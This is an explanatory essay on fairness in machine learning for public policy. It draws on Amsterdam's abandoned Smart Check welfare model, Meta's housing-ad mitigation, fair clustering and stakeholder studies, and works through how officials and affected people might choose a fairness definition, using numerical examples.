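*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) covers four problems closer to real decisions. Three came from partnerships with government agencies, and the fourth used public data from a fundraising website.

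| Programme | Outcome predicted | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Jail booking within a year | White and non-white residents |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Serious safety violation | Higher- and lower-income areas |
| Support for students in San Salvador | Dropping out of school | Students too old for their grade and others |
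| Help for American teachers' funding appeals | Appeal misses its target | Schools with more and less poverty |

Each programme could help only a limited number of cases, such as 500 people in Johnson County and 10,000 students in San Salvador. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore wanted the model to find the same share of those in need in each group, a criterion called equal opportunity. Without a correction, the share was 50% higher for white people in the mental health project, and the gap in the school project reached 250%.

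They set group thresholds that equalised these shares without changing the number of places, then tested the thresholds on data from a later period. In every project, there was a change of at most one percentage point in the proportion of selected cases that had the outcome. In Johnson County, the gap between Black and white residents almost disappeared.

A hypothetical programme with 500 places shows how the loss can be so small. Before the correction, it selects 400 people from group A and 100 from group B. The designer then moves 80 places from A to B.

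| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome found in group A | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 198 of 1,000 (19.8%) |
| People with the outcome found in group B | 60 of 500 (12%) | 99 of 500 (19.8%) |
| Selected people who have the outcome | 300 of 500 (60%) | 297 of 500 (59.4%) |

Of the 80 people who lose their places, 42 have the outcome, compared with 39 of the 80 who replace them. When places are scarce, many people in need fall just below the threshold, so swapping a few places only slightly reduces the number of people in need who get one. Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses in programmes with more places, or where the data predict much less well for one group.

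A more complicated approach, which chose the best model for each group separately, did worse. It was less successful at closing the gap for Hispanic residents, who were only about 11% of the people in the Johnson County data. Rodolfa and colleagues think that with so few people, a model could by chance look better than it was.

But a correction that barely reduces accuracy may still fail to help the intended group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that equalising the same measure in the care management programme would reduce accuracy only slightly but take places away from Black patients. The 2020 results come from historical records, so they show who would have received help but not whether the help did any good. A four-month field trial in San Jose confirmed the accuracy of the model's predictions, while the evaluation in Johnson County was still under way.

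### Amsterdam's choice of definition

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate, and it later put a corrected version into live use. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes, and more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of investigations and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

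Amsterdam's model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. The city also chose a type of model whose predictions staff could explain. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) warned the city's developers against the common misconception that fairness is a purely technical problem.

The fullest account of the statistics is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall picture. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show why the choice of definition mattered:

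| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Among people flagged, share flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged people as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the second, which is predictive parity in another form, because it thought that measure was more about efficiency than harm to vulnerable groups. By the second measure, the model was slightly harsher on Dutch applicants.

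The false positive share spreads the burden across whole groups, including people who really do have something to investigate. It is related to the false positive rate as follows:

false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants had something to investigate. The city measured wrongly flagged applicants as a share of all applicants in each group, and this share was 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, the share flagged (the false positive rate) was 1.7 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. Even if the city had brought its measure to 13.7% for both groups, the false positive rates would have been 26% for Dutch and 34% for non-Dutch applicants. The choice of measure matters less when few applicants have anything to investigate. If only 5% of one group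 and 9% of the other did, equal results on the city's measure would mean false positive rates within about 4% of each other.

### The correction

The first full test, in May 2022, showed a larger disparity by another characteristic, nationality. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and women than men.

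The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, a form of pre-processing. Suppose past investigations found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. The designer can count each of the 60 as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as one and a quarter cases, so that both totals become 50. For Western applicants, the 40 with problems get the larger weight and the 60 without get the smaller one, which also gives 50 and 50. The model is then no longer trained on data in which one group has more problems than the other.

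On the test data, reweighting almost eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants. The city's tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also grew.

The impossibility theorems don't prevent a better model from narrowing several fairness gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far when it calls trade-offs between definitions mathematically guaranteed.

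### The live pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. The bias had reversed, and women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

The training data probably caused much of the excess. It covered about 3,400 people whom the city had already investigated, and more than half of them had a problem, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose half the people in the training data had a problem but only 5% of new applicants do. If people with problems look the same in both sets of data, and so do people without them, the city's threshold score of 0.56 corresponds to a risk of only about 6%. Raising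 the threshold would have reduced investigations, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

Chance may explain some of the gap. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, but the difference would not be statistically significant (z = 1.4).

The investigators' judgements may also have contributed, since they determined which flags counted as wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 people from each group and 30 in each have a real problem. If investigators report problems with 30 of the Dutch applicants and 40 of the non-Dutch, their records will show 70 wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and 60 non-Dutch, although the model made the same number of mistakes in each group. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, which also makes its finding that caseworkers were biased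 against Dutch applicants less certain.

It is also unclear how well the city could compare the model with its staff. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot. But its joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), says a person reviewed the same applications.

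### Why the city stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, announced in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* instead says the city shelved the project in autumn 2024.)

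The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 on the consultants Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. Smart Check's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now lists the model as out of use. The entry still includes the city's claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff.

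Some of the people the system would have assessed had objected long before the pilot. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, describes the council as having provided "valuable input", but its summary of the project does not mention this request.

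Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women worse off even if migrants as a whole fared better. His main objection was to the project's purpose. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

### Meta's housing advertisements

A correction can also work as intended and still leave people worse off. In 2022 Meta settled US Department of Justice allegations of discriminatory advertising. Advertisers choose an audience, but Meta's software determines which of its members see the advertisement. Under the settlement, Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System to reduce disparities between groups in who sees housing advertisements.

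*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports experiments with real advertisements. Meta's mitigation system reduced disparities in ad delivery, but it raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

The settlement allows Meta to reduce a gap by lowering overall access. Suppose $100 used to show a housing advertisement to 600 men and 400 women, and now shows it to 380 of each. The gap is gone, but fewer women see the advertisement than before, and the cost per person has risen from 10 cents to about 13.

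The settlement also uses impressions, the number of times an advertisement appears, rather than the number of people who see it. If 1,000 men see an advertisement for a home once each and 250 women see it four times each, the impressions are equal, but four times as many men as women have learned about the home.

The evaluators also tested their own alternative. It showed advertisements to more people in every group and cost advertisers less, which suggests that Meta could have reduced the disparities without these losses.

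### Clusters that mirror the population

Research on fair clustering has a similar problem, but here the loss can follow directly from the definition of fairness. A clustering algorithm groups people or places by similarity, usually by assigning each to the nearest of several centres. In *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018) required each protected group to have roughly equal representation in every cluster, and justified this by the legal doctrine of disparate impact.

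Chierichetti and colleagues' method first divides the data into fairlets, the smallest sets with the required mix of groups. If the population is half red and half blue, a fairlet can be one red point and one blue point. The algorithm then clusters the fairlets in the usual way. Finding good fairlets can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so the researchers developed efficient approximations. The best fair solution may not assign a point to its nearest centre.

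Whether that matters depends on what the clusters are for. Suppose two villages are 10 kilometres apart, each with four residents, and everyone in one village belongs to a different ethnic group from everyone in the other. A health service wants to assign the eight people to two clinics:

| | Ordinary clustering | Fair clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Residents at the first clinic | Four from one village | Two from each village |
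| Residents at the second clinic | Four from the other village | Two from each village |
| Total distance travelled, one way | 0 km | 40 km |

In an example with eight patients, fair clustering makes both groups travel further without benefiting them. If the eight people were children being grouped into school classes, mixing the groups might be worth the extra travel. The definition of fair clustering is the same in both cases, so it can't determine whether mixing is worthwhile. Disparate-impact law doesn't settle that question either, because it concerns practices that disadvantage a group, and belonging to a cluster is neither an advantage nor a disadvantage until someone acts on it.

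In *Fair Clustering* (2024), Dickerson, Esmaeili and colleagues critique this research more broadly. They describe cases in which fair clustering could cause harm that ordinary clustering would not, and examine what can go wrong when other models use the clusters. Proving that an algorithm finds balanced clusters efficiently is a real result in computer science, but it does not show that balanced clusters are desirable.

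### Faults in the definition, the data and the institution

The fairness definition was at fault in the clinic example, and partly at fault at Meta. A settlement that counted people instead of impressions and barred Meta from reducing any group's access would have ruled out the worst results. Amsterdam's definition also had a weakness, but replacing it would not have saved Smart Check. Equalising false positive rates would have changed who was wrongly investigated without making the model better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

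Smart Check's poor performance came mainly from its data. The city trained the model on people already under suspicion, using labels that depended on its investigators' judgement, and then used it on everyone who applied for welfare. Standard benchmark tests can easily miss a fault like this because researchers usually draw the training and test cases from the same records. Rodolfa and colleagues used a tougher test, choosing thresholds in one period and checking them in the next, but this can't detect a bias present in both periods.

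Institutions were responsible for other failures. The settlement let Meta apply its correction only to small advertisers, and Meta's system passed the cost on to them. Amsterdam was more careful than many public bodies. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. But Amsterdam's elected councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after the city had worked on it for years.

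When the pilot ended, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

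## How designers and domain practitioners can choose a definition together

Amsterdam's officials chose their measure of fairness themselves, and continued the project after a committee that included welfare recipients asked them to abandon it. Researchers have proposed several ways for a model's builders, the people who act on its output and the people it affects to choose a definition together.

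### Guides that lead from questions to a measure

In *Aequitas*, Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) describe a free toolkit for checking models in public programmes. They also drew up a decision tree for choosing a fairness measure. Users first decide whether they care about who gets selected or about who suffers from mistakes. If they care about mistakes, they decide whether the action that follows a flag is punitive, such as a housing inspection that can end in a fine, or assistive, such as help with housing.

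| Action that follows a flag | Mistake that matters most | Measures to compare across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive, or very expensive | Flagging someone wrongly | Share of flagged people without the outcome; false positive rate |
| Assistive | Missing someone in need | Share of unflagged people with the outcome; false negative rate |

Users also pick a reference group, such as the largest group or a historically favoured one, and a tolerance. With a tolerance of 80%, every other group's rate must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference group's.

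The distinction between punishing and helping is useful because it makes people think about what happens after someone is flagged, but it does not settle the COMPAS dispute. For punitive decisions, Saleiro and colleagues recommend either or both of the measures in the first row. One is Northpointe's test in another form, which COMPAS comes close to passing, and the other is ProPublica's, which it fails. The user still has to decide whether to equalise the risk of error among people who are flagged or among people who would not reoffend.

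In Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook*, developers first list the groups that a system might harm and the harms it might do, then use the tree to find a measure.

The tree suits yes-or-no decisions with a recorded outcome. Smith and Beattie (2022), in *RecSys Fairness Metrics*, explain why it does not suit software that recommends music, products or jobs. A recommendation is rarely right or wrong in a way that anyone can check later. Users of the tree also need some knowledge of ethics and policy to answer a question about "punitive" interventions, and most people who build models have no training in either. Smith and Beattie therefore began interviewing practitioners to design a guide for recommender systems. They list choices that such a guide has to cover:

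- whether to protect the people who receive recommendations or those who provide the items, such as musicians
- whether to compare groups or similar individuals
- which part of the system to measure, since one component may find candidates and another rank them
- which measurable quantity can stand in for the harm
- what to compare the results with, and how large a gap to allow.

Changing only the baseline used for comparison can reverse a conclusion about whether a system is fair. Suppose women make up 30% of the artists on a music service and recorded 20% of its songs, and 25% of the songs it recommends are by women. Women are then under-represented relative to their share of artists but over-represented relative to their share of songs.

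Smith later expanded this work into a dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), which draws on five studies with more than 100 users, providers, practitioners and experts, and sorts measures into separate categories for consumers and providers. She defends "pragmatic fairness", which means accepting an imperfect but satisfactory evaluation within the limits a business sets. This is realistic about how companies work, but an evaluation that satisfies a company may not satisfy the musicians whose songs it never recommends. Someone outside the company may therefore need to help decide what is satisfactory.

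Both guides assume that whoever answers the questions has the knowledge and the right to do so. Saleiro and colleagues report that their website had more than 2,400 sessions within months of its launch, which is evidence that people were interested in it, but not that they made better choices.

### Asking the people involved

A technically good system can fail because its designers did not consult the people it would affect. In Boston, researchers designed a tool for setting school start times that would cut the cost of buses, improve racial equity and suit the sleep patterns of older and younger children. The city never adopted the tool, which did not account for families with children at several schools and would have been hardest on poorer parents with inflexible jobs.

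Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, recount that case and propose a way to find out earlier what people think. They interviewed four parents and eight social work students, most with social work experience, about a tool like the one that call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use when someone reports suspected child abuse. In sessions of about 90 minutes, participants compared invented cases, looked at the tool's error rates for different groups, and said whether a fair algorithm should meet each of three criteria. They answered separately for five characteristics, including the child's age and the family's race.

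| Criterion | Share of answers in favour |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 67% |
| Demographic parity | 43% |
| Leaving the characteristic out of the model | 42% |

The support for equalized odds is weaker than it looks, because the researchers described it as equal accuracy at identifying high-risk and low-risk cases, which few people would oppose. Two participants also gave opposite answers despite holding much the same view. One supported equalized odds for every characteristic but did not want accuracy lowered for any group, while the other opposed it because it might lower a group's accuracy.

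Participants also understood the questions differently. Some thought the interviewer was asking whether equal rates were enough for fairness. Others thought the question was whether equal rates were necessary, or whether anyone should force an algorithm to produce them. A designer who counted only the yeses and noes would have combined answers to three different questions.

Participants also disagreed about particular cases. All of them agreed on only one of 14 pairs of cases, giving priority to the more serious allegation. When two cases differed only in the child's age, six participants would have put the younger child first and five would have treated both alike.

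The participants also disagreed about whether a flag was good or bad for a family. One wanted families of colour to have priority over white families, reasoning that the system should help those who need it. But an investigation can also end with the agency taking a child away, and many people already worry about how many Black children are in foster care. A user of the Aequitas tree would have to classify the decision as punitive or assistive, which is part of what the participants disagreed about. The researchers recruited the parents through social media and parent groups, so the study provides little evidence of what families under investigation think.

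In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) let members of the public make more of the decisions. Thirty people without training in AI each spent nearly two hours with a model that rates applicants' credit. They chose which features the model's results should be fair across, matched each feature with a fairness measure and set the largest gap they would accept. The main results cover 26 of the 30 participants.

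Researchers who use this dataset usually check three features: age, sex and foreign-worker status. The participants chose six on average, and 25 of the 26 chose both legally protected characteristics and other features. Their choices included whether the applicant had given a telephone number (15 participants), the number of dependants (12) and the purpose of the loan (10). Twenty participants used different measures for different features. Counterfactual fairness was the most popular measure, with 31 of 128 choices, followed by measures that participants devised themselves, with 28, and nobody chose demographic parity.

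The participants also set strict tolerances, which averaged 6% for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2% for equalized odds between foreign workers and others. Luo and colleagues contrast these figures with the 20% that a legal benchmark allows and the 10% common among developers.

Several features of the study make these preferences hard to apply:

- "Counterfactual fairness" here meant changing one feature and leaving everything else the same. A lender can pass that test perfectly by deleting the feature, so a 6% tolerance is less demanding than it sounds.
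- The legal benchmark is a ratio of selection rates, so it is not on the same scale as the other tolerances.
- Participants explored results for only 200 applicants. If 40 were in one group and 160 in the other, and the model approved about 70% of each, the margin of error for the gap would be about 16 points. Nobody could tell whether a model met a 5-point tolerance.
- The data come from the German Credit dataset, which does not reliably record applicants' sex, although sex was one of the two most popular features.
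- The researchers left out four people who thought fairness meant judging applicants only on their ability to repay. Including them would have reduced the apparent support for comparing results between groups.

The study is better evidence that people notice possible unfairness outside the usual list. A lender who heard that many applicants considered the telephone question irrelevant could check whether the question improved predictions, and drop it if it did not.

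Employers and applicants want different things from the same system. In *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people connected with a Danish recruitment agency whose software suggests candidates to its recruiters: ten recruiters, 16 other employees, nine job seekers and five company representatives.

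When asked what fairness meant, most interviewees said that qualified candidates should get equal treatment whatever their age or sex, which is a form of individual fairness. When the researchers later asked interviewees how they would judge a list of 20 recommended candidates, many began comparing groups. They reasoned that if five of the 25 qualified people in the database are women, about one in five of those contacted should be a woman. Only one interviewee fully supported equal quotas.

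Kaya and Bogers match this answer to conditional demographic parity, which here means selecting the same share of qualified people from each group. This is close to equal opportunity with "qualified" as the outcome, so its fairness depends heavily on who decides who is qualified. One sales employee counted cultural fit as a qualification. Kaya and Bogers also warn that past inequality may have left women with less of the required experience.

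The interviewers may have partly caused the shift from individuals to groups. After the first question, they gave everyone the interviewers' own definition of fairness, which was about systems that perform differently for different groups. Some concerns didn't fit any measure. For example, three job seekers said that fairness included an employer telling them why it had rejected them.

### Common words and separate roles

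People who choose a definition together may not notice that they mean different things by the same word. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) argues that the COMPAS dispute became so bitter partly because participants did not make clear how they were assessing fairness. The paper proposes a "fairness analytic", a set of dimensions that lawyers, social scientists and engineers can use to spell out what they each mean by fairness, and illustrates it with criminal risk scores.

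Even technical terms can have more than one meaning. Most researchers use "demographic parity" for equal selection rates, but Saleiro and colleagues use it for equal numbers of people selected from each group. If a programme has 400 places for a group of 3,000 and a group of 1,000, the first meaning gives them 300 and 100 places, and the second gives them 200 each. An official who approved "demographic parity" without seeing an example might not get the policy she expected.

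A shared vocabulary can prevent disputes of this kind, but some disagreements remain even when everyone understands the terms. Hedden and Hellman, for example, agree on what a false positive rate is but disagree about what it shows.

Good communication also depends on who talks to whom, and when. Yan and colleagues identify communication between teams as one of the main organisational obstacles to fairness work at large technology companies. Smith and Beattie add that if a company sets no common values, its teams may adopt conflicting measures. Saleiro and colleagues divide the work by role. Data scientists check candidate models before choosing one, and policymakers run their own check before accepting it and periodically afterwards. Policymakers can therefore refuse a model, though this is only realistic if they see the results before the agency has spent most of its money.

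### Whether people can choose before they see the options

Most of these methods ask people for their values before building the model. Lindblom's account of how officials make policy, which Narayanan applies to algorithms, suggests why this may not work. Lindblom held that nobody can usefully rank values such as liberty and safety in the abstract, because a person's preference depends on how much of one they must give up for the other. Someone might release 100 defendants if that led to one more robbery, but not if it led to 50. Because designers must specify software's goal in advance, Narayanan worries that the most persistent party will get its way.

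The interviews partly support Lindblom. The two participants who gave Cheng and colleagues opposite answers were both reacting to a drawback that the question did not mention. Ten of Luo and colleagues' 26 participants changed their priorities after working with the measures, but most moved only one feature. On average, Cheng's participants gave the same answer for more than four of the five characteristics. People therefore seem to have fairly stable general views, but a designer cannot tell from those views which trade-offs people would accept.

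Narayanan suggests discussing values while building and evaluating models, so that people can see what each trade-off would mean. A county could show a panel several working models and tell it how many people each would wrongly detain, instead of asking whether error rates should be equal. Lindblom's account also suggests that people who disagree can sometimes support the same policy for different reasons. A defence lawyer who cares about liberty and a treasurer who cares about the cost of jail might both choose the model that detains fewest people.

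This reply is plausible but untested. None of the three interview studies compared people who saw alternative models with people who answered abstract questions. Whoever builds the models also chooses the options, and may present them in a way that favours one.

People may still disagree after seeing the options. Luo and colleagues suggest adopting the most popular measures and tolerances, letting people negotiate, or searching for a model that meets as many demands as possible. Choosing by popularity could let people who will never be subject to the algorithm outvote those who will. Negotiation can end in deadlock and is hard to organise for thousands of people. Methods for finding a model that meets the most demands are still at an early stage, and some of the demands will be mathematically incompatible.

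Designers may also have no right to choose a definition. Narayanan argues that people who build models for public bodies lack the authority to decide questions of value. Interviewing a dozen parents does not give them that authority, because the parents were not elected either. Designers can prepare the options and the people affected can say what is wrong with them, but an official who answers to the public should make the decision. The options should include not using a model. Otherwise, designers may ask people how to run a system that those people think should not exist, as happened with Amsterdam's committee.

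### A procedure for the two-group example

The earlier example of two groups of 1,000 can show how the pieces fit together. Suppose a county has calibrated scores for the risk that each of 2,000 defendants will have a new arrest:

| Score | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 250 | 150 |
| 60% | 250 | 150 |
| 40% | 250 | 50 |
| 20% | 250 | 50 |
| 10% | 0 | 600 |

Flagging everyone with a score of 60% or more reproduces the earlier figures, with 500 people flagged in group A and 300 in group B. The county could then work through seven steps, some of which have much better support than others:

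| Step | Who supplies the answer | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and who bears each error | Elected officials, after hearing from the people affected | Reasonable proposal |
| 2. Check the recorded outcome | Lawyers, caseworkers and the people affected, working with analysts | Good evidence: predicting cost caused the health algorithm's bias |
| 3. Choose the groups | The law sets a minimum, and the people affected can add to it | Some evidence: lay people name features that experts leave out |
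| 4. Pick measures and tolerances | Officials choose, and analysts explain what each choice means | Reasonable proposal; answers vary with the wording |
| 5. Compare candidate models | Analysts build them, and a panel of those affected advises officials | Good evidence that fairer models can exist; none that a panel chooses better after seeing them |
| 6. Record who decided | The official responsible | Reasonable proposal |
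| 7. Monitor the results | Staff and an independent auditor | Good evidence: Amsterdam's live pilot revealed faults that earlier tests had missed |

### The scores used for detention

Suppose first that the county uses the scores to decide whom to jail before trial. False positives harm defendants who are wrongly detained and their families, while false negatives harm the victims of later crimes. Former detainees, victims and judges can describe these harms, but elected officials must decide whether the county may detain people for predicted crimes at all.

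Next, someone has to find out what a new arrest in the records represents. Defence lawyers may know that many arrests are for missed court dates, or that police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily. An analyst could then restrict the outcome to arrests for serious crimes and compare arrest figures with surveys of victims. Other faults can enter later. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2023), a workbook for the public sector from The Alan Turing Institute, maps biases across the life of a project. This example assumes that the county has done these checks and found the figures reliable.

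The law will require a comparison by race and sex, and former detainees might ask for one that covers people without a fixed address. The analyst has to say which comparisons the data can support. If the county divided group A into 20 subgroups of 50, about 25 people in each would have no new arrest, so a false positive rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

Because a flag leads to punishment, officials choose the false positive rate and provisionally allow a gap of 5 points. The analyst presents three policies:

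| | Detain at 60% or above | Detain at 80% or above | Detain at 80% in group A and 60% in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly detained in group A | 150 (30%) | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Wrongly detained in group B | 90 (12.9%) | 30 (4.3%) | 90 (12.9%) |
| Gap in false positive rates | 17.1 points | 5.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Released people with a new arrest, both groups | 240 | 480 | 390 |

Only the third policy meets the tolerance, but it does not help group A more than the second does, because the court wrongly detains 50 people from that group under both. The third narrows the gap by detaining another 150 people from group B, 60 of whom would have had no new arrest. Someone who thinks a 60% risk justifies detention has a reason to prefer the first policy, and someone who disagrees has a reason to prefer the second. The third makes sense only if detention does more harm in group A, or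 if equal rates matter enough to outweigh these drawbacks. It also sets a different standard for each group, which may be unlawful.

A panel that answered only the abstract question about equal error rates could have ended up with the third policy without knowing any of this. After seeing the table, it might recommend the second policy and accept a gap of 5.7 points. With groups of this size, the margin of error for that gap is about 3 points, so the data cannot show whether the policy exceeds the 5-point limit. The result also depends on how the tolerance is defined. Under the 80% rule in Aequitas, all three policies fail, because group A's false positive rate is 2.3 times group B's under the first two and 0.78 times under the third.

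The panel should also see figures for the judges' existing decisions and for releasing everyone with reminders of their court dates. The officials should record who made the choice, which options they saw and why they rejected the others, so that a defence lawyer can challenge the reasoning. Lenders already write similar memos for their examiners.

The county cannot calculate the new false positive rate directly from its records because it never learns whether the people it detained would have been arrested again. It can still monitor how many people are detained in each group, how often judges depart from the scores, and whether released people with the same score are arrested equally often in both groups.

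### The same scores used to offer help

Now suppose the county uses the scores to offer 400 places on a scheme that provides housing and job support. Exactly 400 people have a score of 80%, so the county would choose the same people as under the second detention policy.

When the list is used to offer help rather than to detain people, someone who gets an unnecessary place loses little, but someone who needs a place and is missed may lose a great deal, so the measure changes from the false positive rate to the false negative rate. The scheme reaches 200 of the 500 people in group A who would have a new arrest and 120 of the 300 in group B, which is 40% of each. The false negative rate is therefore 60% in both groups, so the list has no gap on this measure, although it failed the 5-point tolerance for detention.

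Designers and practitioners also need to recheck the recorded outcome, because an arrest is a poor sign of who needs housing. Suppose a survey finds that 400 people in each group have no stable home, and that 150 of them in group A and 80 in group B would get one of the 400 places. The scheme would reach 37.5% of group A's homeless people but only 20% of group B's. Caseworkers and homeless people are the most likely to notice this problem. To fix it, the county would need a model that predicts housing need instead of arrests.

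If the scheme's purpose is to prevent new arrests, the original scores are a more reasonable guide. The people affected may also want to compare them with other ways of sharing out the places:

| | Highest scores first | Equal numbers from each group | Lottery among people scoring 60% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in group A with the outcome who get a place | 200 (40%) | 160 (32%) | 175 (35%) |
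| People in group B with the outcome who get a place | 120 (40%) | 150 (50%) | 105 (35%) |
| Total | 320 | 310 | 280 |

The lottery figures are averages. Equal numbers would satisfy demographic parity and reach only ten fewer people in total, but group A would make up a much smaller share of the people reached than of the people at risk. Group A's residents might object to this option, while a funder who distrusted the arrest records might prefer it.

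The lottery reaches the fewest people at risk, but it would give the county information that the other two cannot. Once someone has received help, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (2019) explains that true and false positive rates for offers of help therefore depend on outcomes that the data never contain. A person who got a place and stayed out of trouble may have benefited from it or never needed it.

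Applicants might accept a lottery when 800 people have a good claim to 400 places. After a year, the scheme's organisers could compare arrests among winners and losers of the lottery within each group, and learn whether the scheme had worked for either group.
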